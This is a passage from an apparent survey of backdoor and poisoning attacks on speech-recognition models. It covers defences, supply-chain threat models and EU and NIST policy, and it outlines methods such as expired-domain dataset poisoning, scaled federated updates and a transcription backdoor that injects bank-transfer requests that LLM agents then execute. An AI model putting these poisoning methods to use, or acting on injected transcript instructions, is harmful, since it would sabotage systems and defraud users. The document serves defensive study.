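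Filters with lower limits quickly damage recognition. In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three networks that identify speakers. Its trigger delays frequencies around 4,000 Hz without changing any frequency's volume. By their formula, the delay is about 12 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz and 2 milliseconds at 3,400 Hz. When they filtered out everything above 3,400 Hz, clean accuracy on two of the networks fell from about 99% to less than 14%, but the attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time.

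The 96% success rate is surprising, since the filter should have removed most of the delayed sound. Perhaps the filter cut off the high frequencies too gradually. The damaged networks may also have labelled many filtered recordings without the trigger as the target speaker, in which case the 96% overstates how well the trigger survived.

### Voice activity detection

Voice activity detection finds the parts of a recording that contain speech, so that software can discard the rest. Bartolini and colleagues used a detector called Silero to protect Whisper from the industrial sounds they had used as triggers. Silero cuts the recording into chunks of 32 or 64 milliseconds and scores how likely each one is to be speech. The software drops chunks that score below a threshold and joins the others. Bartolini and colleagues also turned the volume down before running Silero and restored it afterwards,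 because lower volume reduced the scores of other sounds but hardly affected those of speech.

Bartolini and colleagues tested five backdoored models, each with a different trigger and a poisoning rate of 2%. Silero almost completely blocked the finger snap and the hydraulic lift at every threshold. The car horn and the forklift alarm were harder to remove when they followed speech or occurred over background chatter. In the worst case, a car horn after speech, the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. Silero's score for a chunk also depends on the chunks before it, so they suspect that a long sentence can keep the score above the threshold during a short horn that follows. These figures are averages over several volume settings and chunk lengths, so the best combination may do better.

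Strict settings raised the word error rate on clean recordings from 1% to as much as 9.5%, while the settings that Bartolini and colleagues recommend raised it to 4% or 5%. In ten instructions of ten words each, that means about four or five wrong words instead of one. Even with the extra processing, Whisper and Silero together took less time than the recording lasted.

The trigger did not overlap with a spoken instruction in any of these tests. If rain falls while somebody is talking, the same chunks contain both rain and speech, so a detector that keeps the speech also keeps the rain. Short added silences can also serve as triggers. Bartolini and colleagues mention a test in which Silero and another detector failed to stop them, although the testers had apparently not adjusted the detectors' settings.

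### Masking the trigger

To remove a sound that overlaps with speech, Xin and Lv delete parts of the spectrogram. For every frequency and moment, a mask *M* keeps the energy if the speech *X* is stronger there than the trigger *N*:

*M* = 1 if |*X*|² > |*N*|², otherwise *M* = 0

In use, the software has only the mixture of the two, so a neural network estimates the mask from five neighbouring frames at a time. The table shows the results for a convolutional keyword spotter with ten words.

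| Trigger | Attack success before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 Hz tone | 99.1% → 2.7% | 97.2% → 93.9% |
| Environmental sound | 98.8% → 4.1% | 97.0% → 86.4% |
| Random noise | 99.3% → 2.3% | 96.9% → 60.4% |

Masking works best when the trigger occupies few frequencies. A random-noise trigger is spread over the whole spectrogram, so removing it also removes much of the speech. Masking reduces accuracy only on recordings that a detector has flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean clips, a loss of 10.6 percentage points on those clips lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

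Training the mask network is the greater difficulty. Xin and Lv used 100 triggered clips and matched them with clean ones, usually of the same word. To compute an exact mask, a defender needs the same recording with and without the trigger, and is unlikely to have both when the attacker is unknown.

### Triggers that are part of the speech

A trigger can be a higher pitch, an angry tone or a particular person's voice. Such triggers occur at the same frequencies and times as the words, so filters and voice activity detection cannot remove them, and the defender has to change the speech itself.

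Voice anonymisation can block triggers that depend on a speaker's voice by altering a recording so that listeners or software can no longer match it to the speaker. *You Are the Trigger* tests two methods on backdoors that respond to the voices of the actors Dev Patel and Naomi Watts. One method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but preserves rhythm and intonation. It reduced the attack success rate from 42–66% to 3–13%, depending on the model and speaker. The other transcribes the speech and generates a new recording in a different voice, which reduced the rate to 0.6% or less.

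An attacker who expects anonymisation can prepare the backdoor for it. In tests, such attacks succeeded 53% to 99% of the time on anonymised speech, and seven of the eight success rates were higher than those of the original attack on unaltered speech. This suggests that the models had partly learned to respond to the sound of the anonymisation software. If so, other people's anonymised speech could also activate the backdoor, which would make the company more likely to notice it.

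Anonymisation also limits what a system can do. It is useless for a system that has to identify speakers, and a speech language model may lose the tone of voice it needs to judge emotion. If the anonymisation software generates new speech from a transcript, any errors in that transcript also reach the main model, including those caused by a backdoor in the software.

### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

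Pruning means deleting units from a network. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues used it to repair a spoken-digit recognition network with a backdoor triggered by noise. They ran clean clips through the network and measured the average activity of each unit in the last convolutional layer. They deleted units starting with the least active, and stopped when accuracy on clean clips had fallen by about four percentage points. They then fine-tuned the network on clean clips, which took a few minutes and restored most of the lost accuracy.

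They also tried to repair a pruning-resistant backdoor, which uses the same units as normal recognition.

| Repair | Ordinary backdoor: clean accuracy | Attack success | Pruning-resistant backdoor: clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 77.0% | 98.8% | 78.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 99.0% | 43.5% | 98.8% | 52.0% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 98.8% | 2.0% | 98.6% | 0.0% |

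Fine-tuning alone often fails because training on clean clips does not change the outgoing weights of units that respond only to the trigger. Pruning deletes those units. In the pruning-resistant network, clean speech activates the units that carry the backdoor, so fine-tuning can change their weights. This explanation is incomplete, because the backdoor in that network still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning alone.

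### Later tests on keyword spotters

The good result from 2018 did not hold for other networks. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Zhou, Lin and Liu, 2025) tested seven attacks on Speech Commands at a poisoning rate of 10%, giving the defender clean clips amounting to 5% of the training data. The table shows the attack success rate, then the clean accuracy, each averaged over ten words.

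| Network | No repair | Pruning, then fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | 91.7% / 94.5% | 25.0% / 31.6% | 9.7% / 90.4% |
| LSTM | 94.9% / 94.8% | 79.6% / 70.9% | 10.9% / 87.1% |
| Small convolutional | 99.6% / 90.6% | 65.0% / 63.2% | 32.2% / 80.6% |
| KWT (transformer) | 96.0% / 91.3% | 20.2% / 71.5% | 16.6% / 84.3% |
| EAT (audio classifier) | 99.5% / 95.5% | 0.0% / 10.0% | 2.9% / 95.1% |

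Pruning followed by fine-tuning completely stopped the attacks on EAT, but cut its accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing among ten words. The comparison may be unfair to the older method, because Zhou and colleagues probably deleted many more units than Liu and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning after accuracy fell by about four points, whereas ResNet ended up 63 points below its original accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' test. Fine-tuning without pruning kept ResNet's accuracy above 90%, but three attacks still succeeded 72% to 100% of the time.

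The new method is a form of fine-tuning that also penalises large gradients. If *C* is the usual training error and ∇*C* is its gradient, the program minimises

*C* + λ‖∇*C*‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou and colleagues chose this penalty because the units that contributed to the backdoor had larger gradients on most clean clips than the units used only for normal recognition. In these networks, then, clean speech did affect the units that carried the backdoor. That differs from the idle units in the 2018 digit network and may be why deleting idle units worked so poorly.

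The new method was also unreliable against some attacks. FlowMur, which uses a computed sound as its trigger, succeeded 41.3% of the time on a ResNet that recognises 30 words before the repair and 42.4% afterwards. The repair worked better with more clean data. In tests of three other attacks on ResNet, clean data equal to 2% of the training set left attack success rates of 6% to 12% and accuracy of about 85%. With 10%, success rates were 1% to 5% and accuracy was about 93%. A defender with much more trusted data could consider training a keyword spotter from scratch.

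### Fine-tuning larger models

Larger models are harder to replace, so repairing them matters more. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* presents a backdoor in the speech encoder HuBERT that ruins the transcript whenever a siren sounds. Pruning 60% of the encoder lowered the word error rate on triggered recordings from 98.4% to 37.3%, but raised it on clean ones from 11.4% to 23.4%. Deleting input frames did not help. With 40% of them removed, the error rate was 83.2% on clean recordings and 99.7% on triggered ones.

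Much longer fine-tuning worked better. The usual 25,000 updates on ten hours of transcribed speech left the backdoor intact. With 80,000 larger updates on at least 80 hours of speech, the error rate on triggered recordings fell below 20%, close to the 14.4% that an untampered model has when a siren sounds. This took about 12.8 times as long as the usual procedure. Doubling the audio used to plant the backdoor helped it survive when the defender had up to 60 hours of speech, but not when the defender had much more. For many tasks other than transcription, developers do not have that much labelled audio.

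Fine-tuning had mixed success in removing backdoors triggered by a person's voice. *You Are the Trigger* describes fine-tuning two models on correctly transcribed speech from VoxPopuli, or from VoxCeleb with or without the target speaker. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model and target speaker | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without the target | VoxCeleb with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
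| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Any of the datasets was enough to repair Whisper-medium. On Qwen, VoxPopuli reduced the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%, and most of that reduction came from Patel's backdoor. Correctly transcribed speech by the target speaker removed the backdoor every time, but a defender normally does not know whose voice to include. With only two speakers, it is unclear why Watts's backdoor persisted so much more than Patel's.

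In 2023, *Fake the Real*, by Ye, Mao and colleagues, used converted voices as triggers for keyword spotters and speaker recognition networks. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack's success rate on a keyword spotter from about 99% to roughly half that, but had little effect on a speaker recognition network, even after 20 passes through the data. An earlier paper had described a voice-triggered backdoor as resistant to fine-tuning, which matches only the speaker recognition result.

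The task may explain this difference. Training a network to identify speakers rewards it for distinguishing voices, so this training is unlikely to remove the feature that activates the backdoor, whereas training for transcription rewards it for treating different voices alike. This fits the results for Whisper, but Qwen was also fine-tuned on transcripts, so the task cannot be the whole explanation.

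### Checking a repaired model

Researchers can measure the attack success rate after a repair because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger can measure clean accuracy, but that was high before the repair too, so it does not show whether the backdoor is gone. In their pruning experiments, Liu and colleagues had to delete between 68% and 82% of the units in the last convolutional layer before the attacks on three networks stopped working well, and a defender without the trigger could not tell when pruning had reached that point.

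One possible way to test a repair is to plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and repair the copy in the same way. If the planted backdoor survives, the repair is too weak, but the unknown one may remain even if the planted one disappears. For instance, on ResNet with 30 words, the new method of Zhou and colleagues cut the success rate of a backdoor triggered by a fixed patch in the spectrogram to 1.7%, while the rate for FlowMur stayed at 42.4%.

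Defenders can verify some narrow claims about a speech recognition system. Engineers can play test tones to confirm that a filter blocks everything above 8,000 Hz, which rules out triggers that reach the filter at those frequencies, whatever the model has learned. A company worried that its director's voice could trigger a backdoor can test the model on recordings of the director. If none of 300 independent recordings activates a backdoor, the activation rate for that voice under similar conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. The result doesn't apply to other voices. Someone also has to compare the transcripts with what the director said, since a backdoor may change only one word.

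Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because it starts from weights that the attacker supplied. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker might choose weights that let the backdoor survive. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but also everything else the network had learned, so the defender would have to train it again from scratch. Retraining is practical for a small keyword spotter if the defender has trustworthy recordings. A replacement for Whisper would need hundreds of thousands of hours of audio, far more than anyone could check by ear for new poison.

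## Why the success of speech networks is said to be a security concern

Papers on speech backdoors often begin with how well speech networks work and how widely companies use them. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, for example, argues that the spread of ready-made speech encoders into tasks such as access control should make people ask how far they can trust them. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

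1. Speech networks are accurate enough for people to trust them with actions that matter.
2. That accuracy depends on data, computing power and pretrained models from outside the company that uses the network.
3. Outsiders can tamper with these.
4. A network that can learn speech can also learn a rare hidden rule without losing accuracy.
5. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the rule.

If all five premises hold, a company can install a speech network that passes its tests but that an attacker can still control. The premises only concern whether an attack is possible. How likely an attack is also depends on whether anybody wants to carry one out and has no easier way to get the same result.

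### Actions that depend on a recognised word

Garai and Samui list many uses of keyword spotters. People use them at home to control lights, thermostats and security systems. Call centres use them to route calls, and patients can use them to call for help or operate medical devices. Drivers give voice commands to cars, and factory workers to machines. Yan and colleagues add telephone surveillance and identity checks by voice.

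The harm from a misrecognised word varies greatly. In a call centre, it may send a caller to the wrong department. Someone could die if an emergency device registers a call for help as silence, or if a machine recognises "go" when a worker has said "stop". These lists show where companies use the technology, but not how often a single word is enough to cause harm.

Speech networks also still make so many mistakes that a careful designer would not let a single recognised word decide anything serious. Even Whisper Large v3 gets wrong about one in eight of the values that have to be exactly right. A machine that responds to a spoken "stop" therefore needs a physical switch even if nobody attacks it, and that switch also limits what a backdoor can do.

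Some precautions against random mistakes fail against a backdoor. Suppose a device unlocks a door only after it has recognised "unlock" twice, and the two attempts are independent. If it mistakes other words for "unlock" 2% of the time, it will make that mistake twice in a row only 0.04% of the time. If a backdoor trigger works 97% of the time and is present on both attempts, the door will unlock 94% of the time.

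An attack can do more harm when the transcript goes to an AI agent, a language model that can act through other software. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned two speech recognition models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer whenever they transcribed a target person's speech. The request appeared in 96.9% of that person's transcripts. They then passed the transcripts to GPT-4o and several Claude models with access to a simulated bank, and used a program to check whether the money had moved. The most vulnerable agent made the transfer about nine times out of ten.

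The agents received each transcript as the user's own instruction and had no recording to compare it with. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer agents may be more cautious with payments, but they still could not detect from the text alone that the user had never spoken the last sentence. A real bank might ask the customer to approve the payment on a screen, and a speech backdoor cannot give that approval.

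An attacker who wants one transfer needs only one success. If the backdoor activates with probability *p* for each request, the probability that it activates at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If an attack has a *p* = 20% chance of working on each request, the chance that it works at least once in ten independent requests is 89%. A success rate that looks poor in a research paper may therefore be high enough for theft. Krčo and colleagues point out that a low rate can even help the attacker, because the victim is less likely to notice anything.

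### Dependence on outsiders

The second premise is well supported for speech recognisers, since much of Whisper's accuracy comes from its 680,000 hours of training audio. One person would need about 340 working years to listen to all of it. Few companies can collect that much audio, so most start from a model someone else trained.

The premise that developers depend on outside data and computers is weaker for keyword spotters, some of which have only a few thousand weights. A company can pay people to record its wake word, then train the network on its own computers. Manufacturers that sell millions of smart speakers also have plenty of recordings, so this dependence is smallest for some of the most widely used devices.

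Data that a company owns can still come from outsiders. Customers make the recordings in their homes, and contractors may write the transcripts. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note that developers of language models often get fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but add that the feasibility of this is not well studied. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) says backdoor attacks on speaker recognition are especially plausible because training datasets are outsourced.

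### Volunteer recordings

The easiest way for an attacker to get a recording into a training set is to contribute it. The attack in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* relies on this, because developers often use crowdsourced datasets and malicious participants can upload whatever they like.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs the best-known collection of this kind, Common Voice. Volunteers read out sentences from a website, and other volunteers listen to the recordings and vote on whether they match the text. This makes false-label attacks difficult, because an attacker can't change the sentence and has to say something else, and the voters are likely to reject the clip. An attacker with several accounts could vote for their own clips but couldn't stop others from voting against them.

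A clip with rain in the background and a label that matches its words would probably pass inspection. But such clean-label attacks need far more poisoned clips. If the trigger is rain, the attacker has to poison about half of all the clips of the target word.

An attack's success can also depend on how many speakers' recordings are poisoned. *MASTERKEY* (2023) presents an attack on systems that verify a person's identity by voice. Against one network, D-Vector, the success rate fell to 0% when the attacker had poisoned recordings of fewer than 75% of the speakers. Two others, VGG-M and ResNet-50, were much less sensitive to the share of speakers poisoned. A volunteer who contributes only their own voice could not have attacked D-Vector in this way. Voice-cloning software would let one person pose as many speakers, but that person would have to open many accounts. It is unclear whether keyword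 spotters and speech recognisers differ as much from one another.

### Audio from the web

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can get altered examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this is true of large collections of captioned pictures. The publishers of these datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the pictures themselves.

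The picture at a web address can change after a dataset lists it. If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anybody can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloads the dataset receives the buyer's pictures with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues found that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

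To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They supplied no pictures, but counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also trained a model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%. The model misclassified a picture of their choice in 60% of attempts. This was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, but it shows how little data an attack on a large model can require.

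Another attack uses Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles on fixed dates. The copying program works through the articles in a known order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular page and edit that page just before. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false text remains in the copy.

These experiments used pictures and text, and their results apply only partly to speech. A speech dataset that consists of web addresses has the same weakness in principle. However, much recorded speech is on a few large platforms, where nobody can take over a video by buying an expired domain. OpenAI also has not published the sources of Whisper's training audio, so an attacker would not know which domains to buy.

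In another respect, speech from the web is easier to poison than images. A person who publishes a new recording with subtitles supplies both the sound and the label, which makes false-label attacks possible, whereas the buyer of an expired domain can replace a picture but not its caption. A false sentence at the end of a long, otherwise correct transcript might well get past automatic filters like those Whisper's developers used.

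Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers add a cryptographic hash for every file, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper did not. Checking hashes also rejects files that somebody has harmlessly compressed again, and it cannot detect a trigger that was already in a recording when the publisher indexed it. For datasets like Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues recommend copying pages in random order or waiting until moderators have had time to undo bad edits.

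### Downloaded models

Anyone can upload a model to a public hub, and *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* describes how an attacker could use this. The attacker downloads a clean speech encoder, plants a backdoor, uploads the result and waits for developers to fine-tune it. The attacker does not need the encoder's original training data.

Nor does the attacker know whether a developer will use the encoder to transcribe speech or to identify speakers, so it makes no sense to choose a word or a name as the target output. The attack instead makes the encoder's output useless whenever the trigger sounds. Let *ô* be the output for a recording with the trigger and *v* a fixed list of numbers, such as all ones. The attacker minimises

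κ*D*(*ô*, *v*) + *L*_benign

*D* measures how far apart the two lists are, *L*_benign is a training error that keeps the output useful for ordinary recordings, and κ sets the balance between *D* and *L*_benign. When a siren sounds, the encoder produces nearly the same numbers whatever anyone has said, so the networks that depend on it get no useful information about the speech. The researchers tested this on nine tasks with two encoders and four trigger sounds.

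An attacker who does not know the task can therefore sabotage a system but can't make it give a particular command. To control the output, the attacker has to guess the task or upload a complete recogniser. A complete recogniser also keeps its backdoor if a company uses it unchanged, whereas the transcription backdoor disappeared when Fortier and colleagues reused a poisoned part and trained the rest of the system on clean data.

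Most developers get popular models from the account of the company that made them, but they might choose a stranger's version if they need a specialised vocabulary. In Bartolini and colleagues' scenario, a laboratory downloads an unknown person's dataset because Whisper does not recognise the names of the laboratory's robots. A version of Whisper already adapted to a rare language or a medical speciality could attract users in the same way.

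### Hired training and training on phones

A company that hires another firm to train its model gives that firm control of the whole training process. *You Are the Trigger* assumes an attacker of this kind, such as a dishonest model provider or an employee with access to fine-tuning. This is the most powerful position for an attacker, but it is also risky, because the customer knows who trained the model and can sue or call the police.

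Federated learning spreads the training over users' devices. Garai and Samui describe it as a direction of research for keyword spotters and mention Google's phone keyboard as a working example. Each phone trains a copy of the network on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the weights, Δ_i. The server averages the changes from *n* phones and adds the result to the shared weights *w*:

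*w* ← *w* + (1/*n*) Σ_i Δ_i

When 1,000 phones train a shared network, each one normally has a thousandth of the influence. But the owner of one phone can multiply its changes by 1,000 before sending them, so that they have their full effect on everybody's network. The server can prevent this by limiting the size of the changes it accepts. The attacker would then need many phones or many rounds of training.

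Federated learning protects privacy by keeping recordings on the phones, but this also means the developer can't listen to them or search them for poisoned clips with a method such as activation clustering.

### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

The keyword spotters poisoned with a 21,000 Hz tone show that the fourth premise can be true, because they learned the hidden rule from a few dozen clips and usually lost little or no accuracy. In *A survey of backdoor attacks and defences*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) attribute this weakness to the complexity of neural networks, which leaves many units redundant. Redundant units help an attacker, but the pruning-resistant backdoor in the spoken-digit network worked without them.

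However, networks cannot learn every rule equally well. Loudness, for example, failed completely as a trigger for speech language models. The premise is most likely to hold for triggers that are rare in clean speech and easy for the network to distinguish.

It is less clear whether the premise holds for models trained on huge datasets. If an attacker has to poison a fixed share of the data, the size of the dataset protects the model well. For Whisper, one per cent of the training audio would be 6,800 hours. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, size offers no such protection, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide those examples.

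Souly and colleagues tested this with text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They usually used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, but trained some smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each consisted of the beginning of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the phrase.

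The attack was judged by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion.

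Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, to answer harmful requests if they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

One possible explanation, based on the keyword spotter's training formula, is that clean examples barely change the weight that links the trigger to the target output, however many there are. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates that include poisoned examples. In line with this, their attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch and so shared an update.

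These tests used simple backdoors. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more examples, and whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the later stages that make a language model helpful and safe. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

No comparable experiment with speech appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from Koffas and colleagues, whose attack worked about equally well on their ten-word and 30-word datasets with the same number of poisoned clips. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned clips is what matters, but they also poisoned about the same share of the target word's clips in both datasets.

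If 250 poisoned recordings of 30 seconds each were enough to backdoor a model like Whisper, the attacker would need about two hours of audio, or 0.0003% of the training set. An attacker who had to poison 1% of the training set would need more than 3,000 times as much.

There is also some evidence that more capable speech models learn backdoors more easily. With the same actors' voices as triggers, the attack in *You Are the Trigger* succeeded far more often on the large version of Whisper than on the small one. This result directly supports the claim that success brings a risk, but it covers only one family of models and one kind of trigger.

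### What accuracy tests miss

A test cannot show how the network responds to the trigger if no test clip contains it. The fifth premise can fail only if planting the backdoor also changes how the network handles ordinary speech, which sometimes happens.

*Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) measured such changes for four models on four datasets. Average accuracy was 86.99% for the clean models and 84.63% for the poisoned ones, a drop of 2.36 percentage points. The averages include poisoning ratios of up to 0.6, which the paper calls low to moderate, although at that ratio the attack may alter more than half of the data. This makes the small drop more striking. At higher ratios, accuracy fell sharply, which would make the attack easier to notice.

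A developer would have to test the clean and backdoored models on about 1,700 recordings to be reasonably sure that a 2.36-point drop in accuracy was not due to chance. The greater difficulty is that the developer normally has no clean version of the model for comparison, and an accuracy of 84.63% looks unremarkable on its own.

When somebody has adapted a public model, a developer can compare it with the original. Whisper-medium, for instance, made nearly twice as many errors on one public test after Krčo and colleagues planted their backdoor. But a developer who noticed this could have blamed the fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. The attacker can also run the same public tests first and release only the version with the best scores.

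### Reasons for doubt

Much of the evidence for these attacks comes from small datasets such as Speech Commands, on which researchers can train hundreds of networks. Some studies also use very high poisoning rates. *STEP* tested its detector on attacks that had altered 20% of the data, and the attack in *MASTERKEY* succeeded about 80% of the time at a rate of 15%. An outsider could hardly supply that much of a commercial dataset, but several attacks on keyword spotters worked with less than 1%. A high rate also matters little if the attacker controls the whole training run or uploads a finished model.

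A criminal may have simpler options than a backdoor. Garai and Samui name voice cloning and spoofing as particularly serious concerns for voice-based systems. A thief with the kind of cloning software that Krčo and colleagues used to train their backdoor could phone the victim's bank in the victim's voice, without tampering with any model.

Voice cloning is the better choice for a single fraud, but it works only while the attacker is playing the cloned voice to somebody. A backdoor can change how a model interprets the real person's speech even when the attacker is absent, and one poisoned model can affect everyone who installs it. These advantages matter more to a patient attacker with many targets, such as an intelligence agency, than to an ordinary thief.

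There is little evidence about real incidents. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They searched for one by looking for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed since the dataset appeared. In a collection called CC3M, they found one such domain among those with more than ten pictures, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M.

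That search covered only pictures, so it provides no evidence about speech datasets. Researchers planted every speech backdoor described above as part of an experiment. But attackers do poison training data when they stand to gain from it, as the attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter show.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. People are used to voice assistants mishearing them, so they would probably dismiss a single strange response as an ordinary mistake. When $5,000 goes missing, however, people complain and someone investigates. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence that profitable attacks have not happened than that no unused backdoors exist.

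### How NIST and the EU treat poisoning

NIST treats backdoors as an established type of attack. Its classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what they damage. It lists backdoor poisoning as an integrity violation, which makes a system give wrong results, rather than an availability violation, which stops the system working properly for everybody. For generative AI, which includes speech language models, it also lists backdoor poisoning under privacy, because a backdoor can make a model reveal information.

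Vassilev and colleagues also list model poisoning, which means tampering with the model itself, under supply chain attacks. This matches the route through public hubs and hired training services. Their guidance is voluntary, and they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, which they think depends on the application.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning (the manipulation of pretrained components). These duties cover both poisoned recordings and poisoned encoders.

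The duties in Article 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emotion recognition and remote identification by biometric data | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and such products themselves | 2 August 2028 |

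One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for complying with the Act are late. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, the deadline is 2 August 2030.

For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They could cover a voice-controlled industrial vehicle like the one in Bartolini and colleagues' scenario, if the speech recogniser counts as a safety component.

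Many speech products will fall outside Article 15. Under the amending regulation, a system whose only purpose is user convenience or assistance has no safety function. A smart speaker that switches lights on and off would therefore probably not be high-risk, even though its keyword spotter has the same weaknesses as one in a factory.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues drew on machine learning research to examine Article 15 and Article 55, which has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. They found shortcomings in the rules on robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 obliges developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the developer of a backdoored speech network could state a high figure in good faith. The duty to detect poisoning is more relevant, but the Article specifies no test that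 developers have to pass. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.
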